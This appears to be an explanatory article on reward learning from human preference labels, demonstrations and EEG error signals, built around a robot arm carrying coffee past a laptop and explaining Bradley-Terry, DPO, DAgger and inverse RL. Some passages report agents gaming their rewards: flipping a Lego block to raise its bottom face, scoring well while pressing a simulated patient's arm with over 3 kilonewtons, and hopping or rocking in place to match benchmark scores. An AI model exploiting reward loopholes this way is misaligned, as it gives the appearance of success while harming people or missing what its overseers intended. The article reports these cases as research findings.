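# Human feedback for reinforcement learning: preference labels, demonstrations and neural signals compared

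## How people can train a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the action. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the total reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that assigns rewards. People can also teach the agent more directly by saying which of two behaviours is better, performing the task themselves, or just watching the agent while sensors record how their brains and bodies react.

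A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on), and a segment is a short piece of one. The reward function r(s, a) gives the score for taking action a in state s. A trajectory's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Training only increases the expected return, so anything the programmer wanted but left out of r has no influence on the policy.

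### A cup, a laptop and two routes

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop in the way. Roboticists have used versions of this task for years. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a real arm learned to keep a coffee cup upright and to avoid passing over a laptop at any height. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated an arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions.

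A simplified version has only two routes. The short one takes 4 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, and the long one goes around the laptop and takes 7 seconds. Suppose the programmer gives 20 points for delivering the cup and subtracts 1 point per second, plus a further c points for each second above the laptop. Without discounting, the short route earns 16 − 2c and the long route earns 13, so the agent learns to go around only if c is greater than 1.5.

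A programmer who forgets the laptop (c = 0) gets the short route, and so does one who remembers it and picks the reasonable-looking value c = 1. Dropping the penalties and rewarding only delivery makes things worse. That reward is sparse, because an arm that starts out moving at random may almost never deliver a cup, and without deliveries it has nothing to learn from. The reward can also have loopholes. If the program measures the gripper's position instead of the cup's, the arm could hold the cup over the keyboard while the gripper stays to one side.

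Real agents find such loopholes. DeepMind (2020) described a simulated task in which an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without any stacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from across machine learning, several of which involve similar loopholes.

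The usual remedy is to adjust the reward and try again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams who described their process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Language models can now do much of this tuning, and the rewards they write usually outperform human-written ones. But *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows that policies can score well and still behave badly. In its tests of automated reward design, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark while at one point pressing on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. For simulated walking and crawling, the researchers scripted policies that hopped facing backward or rocked in place, and these scored about as well as the best learned ones. Automation speeds up the search for a reward that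 does well on a target score, but someone still has to supply that score.

### The same task through three channels

A feedback channel is a way for a person to give the agent information about the behaviour they want. Many methods use this information to train a reward model, which estimates the reward function the person has in mind, and then use that model to train the agent.

With a preference label, the person watches a recording of each route and says which is better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses segments only one or two seconds long. If the person chooses carefully and picks the long route, the agent's designers learn that this person's c is above 1.5, but not whether it is 2 or 200.

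To give a demonstration, a person guides the robot's arm round the laptop by hand or steers it with a controller, while the robot records every state and action. The recording contains far more information than a single choice, including how far the cup stayed from the laptop, how fast it moved and how level it was. It also contains behaviour the person didn't intend. Merker and colleagues note that people cannot attend to everything at once, so a teacher may steer carefully round the laptop but pay little attention to how close the hot coffee comes to somebody standing nearby. A learner that treats the whole recording as deliberate will learn the unintended behaviour along with the intended.

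A neural signal requires no action from the person. Someone wearing a cap of electrodes (EEG) watches the arm set off towards the laptop and notices that something is wrong. The EEG then shows an error-related potential (ErrP). *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes this as a negative peak between 80 and 300 milliseconds, followed by a positive one between 200 and 500. A decoder, which is a program that estimates the person's judgment from the recording, might give a 0.7 probability that the person saw an error. The alternative sensor, fNIRS, uses light to track blood oxygen in the outer brain over several seconds. Either sensor can give the agent a reason to avoid what it was just doing, but not a better route. It is also unclear what the person objected to, since a jerky movement could cause a similar response, and surprise and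 attention also affect the recording.

Unlike demonstrations, preference labels and neural signals are evaluative feedback, which conveys a judgment of the agent's behaviour without showing a better one. Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving this feedback to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. This matters for robots because many people who could never steer a seven-jointed arm smoothly can see that it is about to spill coffee.

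### Ratings, corrections and body signals

People have other ways to teach the arm. They can rate the short route two out of five, or correct the arm by pushing it sideways in mid-movement. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that robots should treat such a push as evidence of what the person wants, not as a disturbance to resist. People can also wince, and a camera or pulse sensor can pick up the reaction. A teacher can combine several of these methods. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a robot arm that accepts all three forms of feedback in its title, in any order.

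Most of the terms for classifying human feedback come from two surveys. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses six attributes, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses nine dimensions, drawn from 141 papers. Three distinctions matter most when comparing feedback channels.

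| Input | Evaluates or shows | Explicit or implicit | Usual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Evaluates, by comparing | Explicit | Segments or whole trajectories |
| Rating | Evaluates | Explicit | Anything from one step to a whole trajectory |
| Demonstration | Shows | Explicit | Whole trajectory |
| Correction | Shows, starting from what the robot did | Usually explicit | A few steps, or a whole revised trajectory |
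| Neural signal | Evaluates | Disputed | One moment (ErrP) or several seconds (fNIRS) |
| Body signal | Evaluates; gaze shows where attention goes | Implicit | Segment |

Some of these entries simplify the literature. Kaufmann and colleagues treat demonstrations as initialisations that give the reward model a start before the interaction begins, not as interactive feedback. Metz and colleagues count them as feedback intended to instruct.

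Corrections to a robot's movement are ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these changes. When the researchers placed a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of the models they tested could infer from arm corrections alone that the laptop was what mattered.

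The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is the most troublesome, because two surveys define it differently. Kaufmann and colleagues define explicit feedback as communication meant as feedback, and implicit feedback as a by-product of something else the person is doing. Metz and colleagues also start from whether feedback is deliberate, but their formal definition depends on how it is processed. Explicit input, such as a button press, is usable as it stands, while implicit input needs a statistical model to interpret it. A spoken "not over the laptop!" is therefore explicit under the first definition and implicit under the second. The person's purpose seems the better test for comparing channels, since it tracks how much effort the person has to make. The need for a statistical model can be counted as a source of error instead.

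Almost every scheme classifies neural signals differently. Metz and colleagues list error potentials as unintentional feedback and physiological signals in general as implicit. Kaufmann and colleagues place work on learning from brain signals under critique, which they define as explicit and evaluative, but put facial reactions under social behaviour, which they class as implicit. Zhang and colleagues mention EEG in their chapter on evaluative feedback, with gestures and facial expressions. Poole and Lee propose a third medium, "intrinsic feedback", alongside explicit and implicit feedback, because the brain produces these signals automatically.

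This disagreement is more about where the signal comes from than what it contains. Poole and Lee use "feedback" to mean an indication of how good or bad the agent's behaviour is, and that includes their intrinsic feedback. An ErrP is therefore a noisy rating in content, but it is a separate channel because of how people produce it and what it takes to collect. The separation is less clear in the laboratory when a volunteer has been told to watch for mistakes, because the volunteer is judging on purpose even though the brain response is involuntary. It makes sense to keep neural signals separate, as long as we remember that their closest competitor is a button marked "bad". Showing that they beat demonstrations at what demonstrations do badly would not prove much.

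### Added value and what it costs

The added value of a feedback channel is what an agent learns from it that it would not have learned from the other channels with the same resources. Suppose one group of agents trains on 40 preference labels, another trains on the same 40 labels plus EEG, and the second group does better. This would show that the EEG carries useful information, but not that it has added value, because the time spent fitting caps and tuning decoders could have been used to collect more labels.

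Human time is the easiest demand to measure. Suppose watching both routes takes 11 seconds and choosing between them takes another 4. Ten minutes of work then yields 40 labels, each answering one yes-or-no question. If a demonstration takes 30 seconds including the reset, the same ten minutes yields 20 complete trajectories. These timings are invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off, since a label takes less time than a demonstration but provides less information. An ErrP takes almost no extra time per event if the person is already watching the arm.

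Skill matters most for demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues note that demonstrations require someone who can perform the task well, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging takes less skill, but people can misjudge what they cannot see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated recordings of trained robots for whether the task got done. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks (0.78) but only weakly on assistive-care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that a video does not show. Two raters is a tiny sample, but the problem is general and applies to neural signals as much as to labels, because a person who cannot see that the robot is pressing too hard will not produce an error potential about it either.

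Feedback read from sensors requires the most equipment and calibration. A preference label needs a screen and a button, and a demonstration needs some way to move the robot. Neural signals need a headset and usually a decoder fitted to the individual. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) names per-user calibration as one obstacle to scaling systems that use error-related potentials (ErrPs). All types of feedback contain errors, because people misjudge, lose interest and steer clumsily. Signals that need a decoder also contain the decoder's errors.

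The effort needed to give each kind of feedback depends on who is teaching. Most people can press a button with almost no effort, so a neural signal is worth using only if it picks up what the button misses, such as errors that come too fast or when both hands are busy. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) presents its signals as a way to guide an agent without speaking or moving. People with advanced paralysis, whom much brain–computer interface research set out to help, may be unable to press a button, so a neural signal could be useful to them even if it picks up nothing more than a button press would.

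Several kinds of study provide evidence on what each type of feedback adds, and they answer different questions. Theory can establish what unlimited feedback of one type would reveal about a reward function, given assumptions about how people choose. In simulations, a program plays the teacher, so researchers know the true reward and can provide the same amount of each type of feedback, but the teacher makes only the mistakes they programmed. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that so many studies use simulated teachers because feedback from people is hard to collect. Experiments with people measure real time, effort and error, but only for the tasks and volunteers available to the experimenters. Decoding studies measure how often a computer recovers a person's judgment from a neural recording. To find out whether an agent can learn from that signal, researchers have to train one agent with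 it and another without it. Systems in use show which feedback developers consider worth paying for, though habit and existing tools also influence their choices. No published experiment appears to have compared preference labels, demonstrations and neural signals on one task with the same people, so any judgment about all three has to combine studies that covered one or two.

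## Turning preference labels and demonstrations into a training signal

To turn a preference label or a demonstration into a reward, an algorithm has to assume something about how the person's wishes produced it. The two kinds of feedback share much of their mathematics and differ more in what the agent has to find out for itself.

### From a choice to a probability

The standard model of preference labels assumes that people usually choose the behaviour with the higher total reward but sometimes slip, and slip more often when the options are close. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For two segments A and B with total rewards R(A) and R(B), the Bradley–Terry probability is

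P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably a person's choices follow their reward function. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost never pick the worse segment. With β = 1, a reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better segment, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

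In the coffee task, the long route earns 13 points and the short one earns 16 − 2c, where c is the penalty for each second above the laptop. Someone with c = 2 therefore picks the long route 73% of the time, and someone with c = 2.5 picks it 88% of the time. A person with c = 1 prefers the short route but picks the long one in 27% of comparisons.

Training reverses this calculation, using the person's choices to estimate the reward function. For each label, the cross-entropy loss is −log P, where P is the probability that a candidate reward function gives to the choice the person made. If the person chose the long route, the loss is 1.31 for c = 1, 0.31 for c = 2 and 0.13 for c = 2.5. The loss keeps falling as c rises, so one label, or 40 identical ones, would push the estimate up without limit. Mixed answers give a finite estimate. If the person picks the long route 29 times out of 40, the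 total loss is lowest near c = 2, where the formula predicts that they choose it about 73% of the time.

The person's mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are, so a perfectly consistent person would reveal less. This inference only works if real mistakes follow the formula. β must also be known, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### The reward model and the policy

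Early methods of this kind relied on a few hand-picked features of the task, such as seconds above the laptop. The deep-learning form comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the reward model's predictions.
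2. The program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person as clips one or two seconds long. The person picks one, calls them equal or says they can't compare them.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far, by minimising the cross-entropy loss.

The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the person couldn't compare. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random. Under the Bradley–Terry formula alone, the chance of an error approaches zero when one clip is far better, but people occasionally press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The program trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and asked about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most. This helped less than one might expect, and on some tasks it did worse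 than choosing pairs at random.

Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 labels for each game. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained with human labels beat one trained with the same learning algorithm on the game's own score. An agent that starts out driving at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom scores, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing one.

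The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 labels, and a car in the video game Enduro learned to keep level with other traffic from about 1,300. However, every result with human labels comes from a single training run, and the researchers themselves provided the labels for the new behaviours and for two of the eight robotics tasks.

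The timing of the labels mattered a great deal. One test used simulated labels, all collected at the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. In Pong this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned from clips of poor play and gave unreliable scores once the policy moved beyond them. Labels are therefore most useful when they cover the agent's current behavior, so the person has to be available throughout training.

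### Preferences without a separate reward model

When people label the output of a language model, the segment is usually a single action, a complete answer y to a prompt x. The usual method trains a reward model r on pairs of answers, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the original model, π_ref. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

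The KL divergence measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. Many papers call this weight β, but it is not the rationality coefficient. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers for which the reward model is accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the fact that the best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

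π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. The prediction of the person's choice then contains only the probabilities from the policy and the original model. DPO puts this prediction into the usual cross-entropy loss and adjusts the policy directly.

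Suppose λ = 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the answer the person preferred and halved that of the other. The implied reward difference is 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to a predicted two-in-three chance of the choice the person made. Further training widens the gap, and the largest adjustments come from pairs where the policy's implied ranking contradicts the person's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

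In the original experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the standard method and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO makes labels easier to use, but it gets the same kind of information from them. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose, and in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of labelled answers.

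### Copying a demonstration

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which treats them as a set of questions with correct answers. Each question is a state s the person encountered, and the answer is the action a* they took. The program minimises

loss(π) = −Σ log π(a*|s)

over all the recorded pairs, or the squared error if the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. There is no reward and no trial and error. If a robot records ten readings a second, one 30-second demonstration of the coffee task supplies 300 pairs, and the 20 demonstrations that fit into ten minutes supply 6,000. The demonstrator doesn't even need to operate the machine. Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that learned to follow forest trails from images recorded by a hiker's cameras, matched with the directions in which the hiker walked.

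Small errors can compound in cloning because the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches next. A cloned policy might copy the person almost perfectly along the demonstrated route, then drift two centimetres towards the laptop, into a position that no demonstration covered. It is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes it further from the route.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With T = 300 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes an average of 0.3 mistakes in 300 of the expert's states, but the bound on the extra penalty is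 90.

The square comes from the time remaining after a mistake. With the same numbers, a policy that never recovers from its first error spends an average of 41 of its 300 steps off course. If the task lasts 600 steps, the average rises to about 149, because a first mistake is more likely and more steps can follow it. Mistakes do much less damage in tasks where the policy can recover from small errors.

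More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues used a person's laps to train a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track with no barriers. Extra laps didn't make the kart fall off less often, because a competent driver's laps are similar and contain few examples of recovering from the edge. They also trained a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of how to get free.

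Their solution, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner drive:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the expert which action they would have taken in each state it reaches.
3. Add these answers to the dataset and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

With enough rounds, DAgger reduces the bound on the extra cost to roughly uTε, where ε is the error on the states the learners visited and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can easily recover, as when the arm drifts towards the laptop, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T². This advantage disappears when u grows with T, as it can when the arm tips the cup, because the expert can't put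 the coffee back. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks generally don't have.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track in the kart game, while an earlier iterative method still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The teacher's job is harder, though, because they have to say what they would do in situations they would never have got into. As with preference labels, the person has to respond to whatever the agent does.

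### Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from demonstrations, then trains a policy on that estimate. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical procedure as a loop. The agent tries out a policy, the algorithm compares the result with the demonstrations and adjusts the reward, and reinforcement learning finds a new policy for the adjusted reward. Because the agent trains in its own environment, it encounters the consequences of its mistakes and avoids the mismatch that undermines cloning. However, each pass through the loop may require solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

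Many reward functions could explain the same demonstration, including one that gives zero for everything. The maximum-entropy form, which Zhang and colleagues trace to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues, deals with this by assuming that people are noisy in a particular way. When actions have predictable effects, the probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ is

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′))

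where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced. With only two possible trajectories, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. A preference label is a noisy choice between two options that somebody else selected, and a demonstration is a noisy choice from everything the person could have done.

Suppose the arm can also take a very wide detour that lasts 9 seconds and earns 11 points. With c = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives a 67% chance that the person demonstrates the long route, 24% for the short one and 9% for the wide detour. A demonstration of the long route is therefore evidence against both alternatives, whereas a label comparing the long and short routes provides no direct evidence about the detour.

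To fit c, the algorithm compares the average time above the laptop in the demonstrations with the average the formula predicts, which is 0.49 seconds at c = 2. If no demonstration crosses the laptop, the algorithm raises c. If 5 out of 20 cross it, the demonstrated average is 0.5 seconds, and the estimate of c settles very close to 2 with the other rewards held fixed. The method gets its name because this distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match these averages, so it adds no further assumptions about which trajectories people favour.

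Real tasks have far too many trajectories to list, so the sum in the formula takes a lot of computation. Generative adversarial imitation learning avoids estimating the reward in full. It trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and trains the policy to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's.

A demonstration's advantage under this formula depends on whether the person had all those options. If someone lacks the skill to steer the arm smoothly, but the algorithm still includes the smooth path in the sum, it will wrongly infer that they prefer the jerky one.

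### Ranking demonstrations

Asking people to judge demonstrations as well as give them can reduce this problem. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) takes imperfect demonstrations ranked from worst to best and breaks the ranking into pairs. It then fits a reward model to the pairs with the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used, and trains a policy on that reward. The resulting agent can outperform all of the demonstrators, because the reward model learns what separates a bad attempt from a mediocre one and can extrapolate to better ones.

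A ranking of m demonstrations gives (m² − m)/2 pairs, so 20 coffee demonstrations would give 190. The pairs are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, comparing A with C adds nothing. The person also has to produce the ranking, and no method of sorting 20 recordings by comparing pairs can guarantee the right order in fewer than 62 comparisons.

*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applied T-REX to a surgical robot that moves a cauterising tool to the points where tissue is attached. The method improved on pure imitation by 64% and 45% in two simulated tasks, and a physical robot succeeded in five of seven attempts on cow muscle. No surgeon took part in the simulated training, where a program generated the flawed trajectories and a hidden reward function ranked them without error. The result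 shows that correct rankings can make poor demonstrations useful, but it doesn't show how well people would rank them. Karimi and colleagues cite studies in which untrained people accurately assessed surgical skill from recordings, which suggests that the ranking might not need a surgeon.

Some methods produce preference pairs from demonstrations with no extra human work. They train a policy to imitate the demonstrations, add increasing amounts of noise to its actions and rank the noisier versions lower, on the assumption that they perform worse. This works only if the original policy was good enough for noise to harm it.

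### What the agent has to discover for itself

In practice, the biggest difference between the channels is where the examples come from. A demonstration supplies actions and shows where the good states are, whereas a label only scores behaviour the agent has already produced. If the coffee arm has never grasped a cup, one recording shows it where to put the gripper, when to close it and what the world looks like afterwards. With labels, a person watching the arm move at random can prefer the clip in which the gripper happens to come closer to the cup, and enough such labels will teach the arm to approach it. But the person can't prefer a good grasp until the arm has made something resembling one.

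Labels thus depend on exploration, in which the agent tries things it hasn't tried before. They can also guide exploration, as they did in Enduro, by rewarding partial progress that a sparse reward would miss. This works best when the path to success consists of small visible improvements, and badly when success needs a long sequence of steps that look pointless on their own. In the latter case, even a clumsy demonstration could save a lot of labelling.

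Skilled demonstrations contain few failures, so they give little information about how bad each failure is. Good drivers rarely reach the edge of the track, and twenty demonstrations that steer around a laptop reveal little about how serious it would be to cross its corner. Preference labels can compare two failures directly. They also suit behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot.

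### What people judge in a short clip

All the calculations with labels so far assume that people judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often don't. They compare two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

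Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best available decisions. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable effects,

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [rewards during σ + V*(last state)]

A segment σ of perfect decisions has zero regret, and each poor decision adds regret. The preference probability has the same form as before, with negative regret in place of total reward. In tasks that involve chance, the definition excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket adds the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

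The two models agree on complete trajectories from the same start, but they differ once the coffee clips get shorter. With c = 2, the first second of the long route and the first second of the short one, before the arm reaches the laptop, each earn −1, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. However, the best achievable total is still 13 after the long-route clip, but only 12 after the short-route clip. The regret difference is therefore 1, and the regret model predicts that 73% of choices will favour the long route.

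If people choose by looking at where the arm is heading, but the algorithm is built on the assumption that they add up rewards, it will wrongly learn a low reward for the empty stretch of desk in front of the laptop.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. They taught volunteers the rewards as sums of money, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who passed a comprehension test. The regret model did better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person actually made, so neither model predicted individual choices well.

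Both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on large sets of labels, but the regret model did so more often with small sets. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help it. Without that part, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they don't know the task. It also requires V* for every candidate reward function, and computing V* exactly would mean solving the task again at each update. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that worked on a small grid with simple rewards.

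### Teaching people to fit the model

If people don't choose as an algorithm assumes, one can change the algorithm or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They kept the rewards the same and tried to influence how people used them to compare two paths.

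In the first experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret. This was a proof of concept, because in real use nobody knows the reward in advance. In the second, volunteers learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game but collected their labels in a space game with different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

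The table gives the percentage of labels that matched each model's preferred segment, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Summed-reward model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
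| Different question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

The six increases in the regret column are statistically significant, but the two slight falls are not. In every control group, people already matched the regret model better than the summed-reward model, which supports the earlier findings and left less room for improvement. Volunteers also seemed to find regret more sensible: those who trained on it in the delivery game rated their agreement with it at 6.3 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 for those who trained on summed reward. Regret was harder to apply, however, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why the training didn't carry over to the new game. In a further experiment, which added tunnels that moved the van to random places, new questions produced no significant shift towards the intended models.

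The steered labels usually produced better reward functions as well. The clearest exception was training people to use partial return in the same game. Their labels fitted the model much better, but the learned rewards remained poor. This happened because the summed-reward model cannot detect a constant added to the reward at every step, and in a game that ends, such a constant can determine whether the van tries to finish.

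These experiments are small, and the significance tests are based on the number of labels, even though only nine or ten people supplied them in most groups. The researchers also excluded many volunteers for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on wording. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from each of two groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the volunteers who remained may not have been comparable across groups.

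Changing the question takes no extra time, but training doubled the typical session from about 15 minutes to 30. The trained and untrained groups labelled the same number of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether using the extra 15 minutes to collect more labels from untrained people would have worked better.

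## What each channel can reveal in theory

Theory can compare the channels on a common scale by measuring how much one answer is worth to the agent. The results are a better guide to a channel's best case than to its performance in practice.

### One formula for three channels

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice. Describing a channel takes two ingredients. The choice set contains all the options the person had, including those nobody showed them. The grounding function ψ translates each option into a robot trajectory, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press or a shove. The probability that the person picks option x is then

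P(x) = exp(β·R(ψ(x))) / Σ exp(β·R(ψ(x′)))

where the sum covers every option x′ in the choice set and β is the rationality coefficient, as before.

An off switch illustrates grounding. Pressing it stands for the trajectory in which the robot continues until the press and then stays still, and not pressing it stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete. A press therefore works as a comparison between the two trajectories, even though nobody asked the person to compare them.

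Jeon and colleagues don't cover brain signals. The closest type of feedback they cover is reward and punishment, where a person chooses +1 or −1. They cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot relative to what they expected of it, so +1 stands for what the robot did and −1 for what the person expected it to do. An error potential is also a response to something unexpected, so it could reasonably be modeled the same way.

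| Channel | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could perform | Itself |
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | Itself |
| Decoded good/bad signal | "Good" and "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person expected |

The neural signal also has to pass through a decoder. If the decoder is right with probability q, the agent receives "good" with probability q·P(good) + (1 − q)·P(bad).

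The template fails when the robot does exactly what the person expected. Both options then stand for the same trajectory, so the formula gives a 50% chance of "bad", even though the person shouldn't produce an error potential at all. Treating the signal as a rating causes a different problem. In the notation of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), every score a person might give stands for the trajectory they are rating. The formula alone would make all scores equally likely, so a rating needs an extra rule that links high scores to high rewards.

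### How much one answer tells the agent

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. To count bits in the coffee task, suppose a neighbour now sits beside the long route, and the agent considers three goals equally likely. The person may care only about speed, may also want to protect the laptop (c = 4), or may want to protect both the laptop and the neighbour, with 5 points off for passing close to the neighbour. These are the total rewards:

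| Goal | Short route | Long route | Wide detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Protect the laptop | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Protect the laptop and the neighbour | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The agent starts with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the goal. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer reduces that uncertainty:

gain = average of log₂[P(x | goal) / P(x)]

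The average is over the goals and the answers that a person with each goal might give. P(x) is the probability of answer x before the agent knows the goal.

With β = 1, a person who cares only about speed demonstrates the short route 95% of the time. Someone protecting the laptop demonstrates the long route 88% of the time, and someone protecting the neighbour too takes the wide detour 91% of the time. One demonstration therefore comes close to identifying the goal, with an expected gain of 1.11 bits. The most informative comparison, between the short route and the wide detour, gains 0.74 bits. It separates people who care only about speed from everyone else, but it can't show whether the others care about the neighbour.

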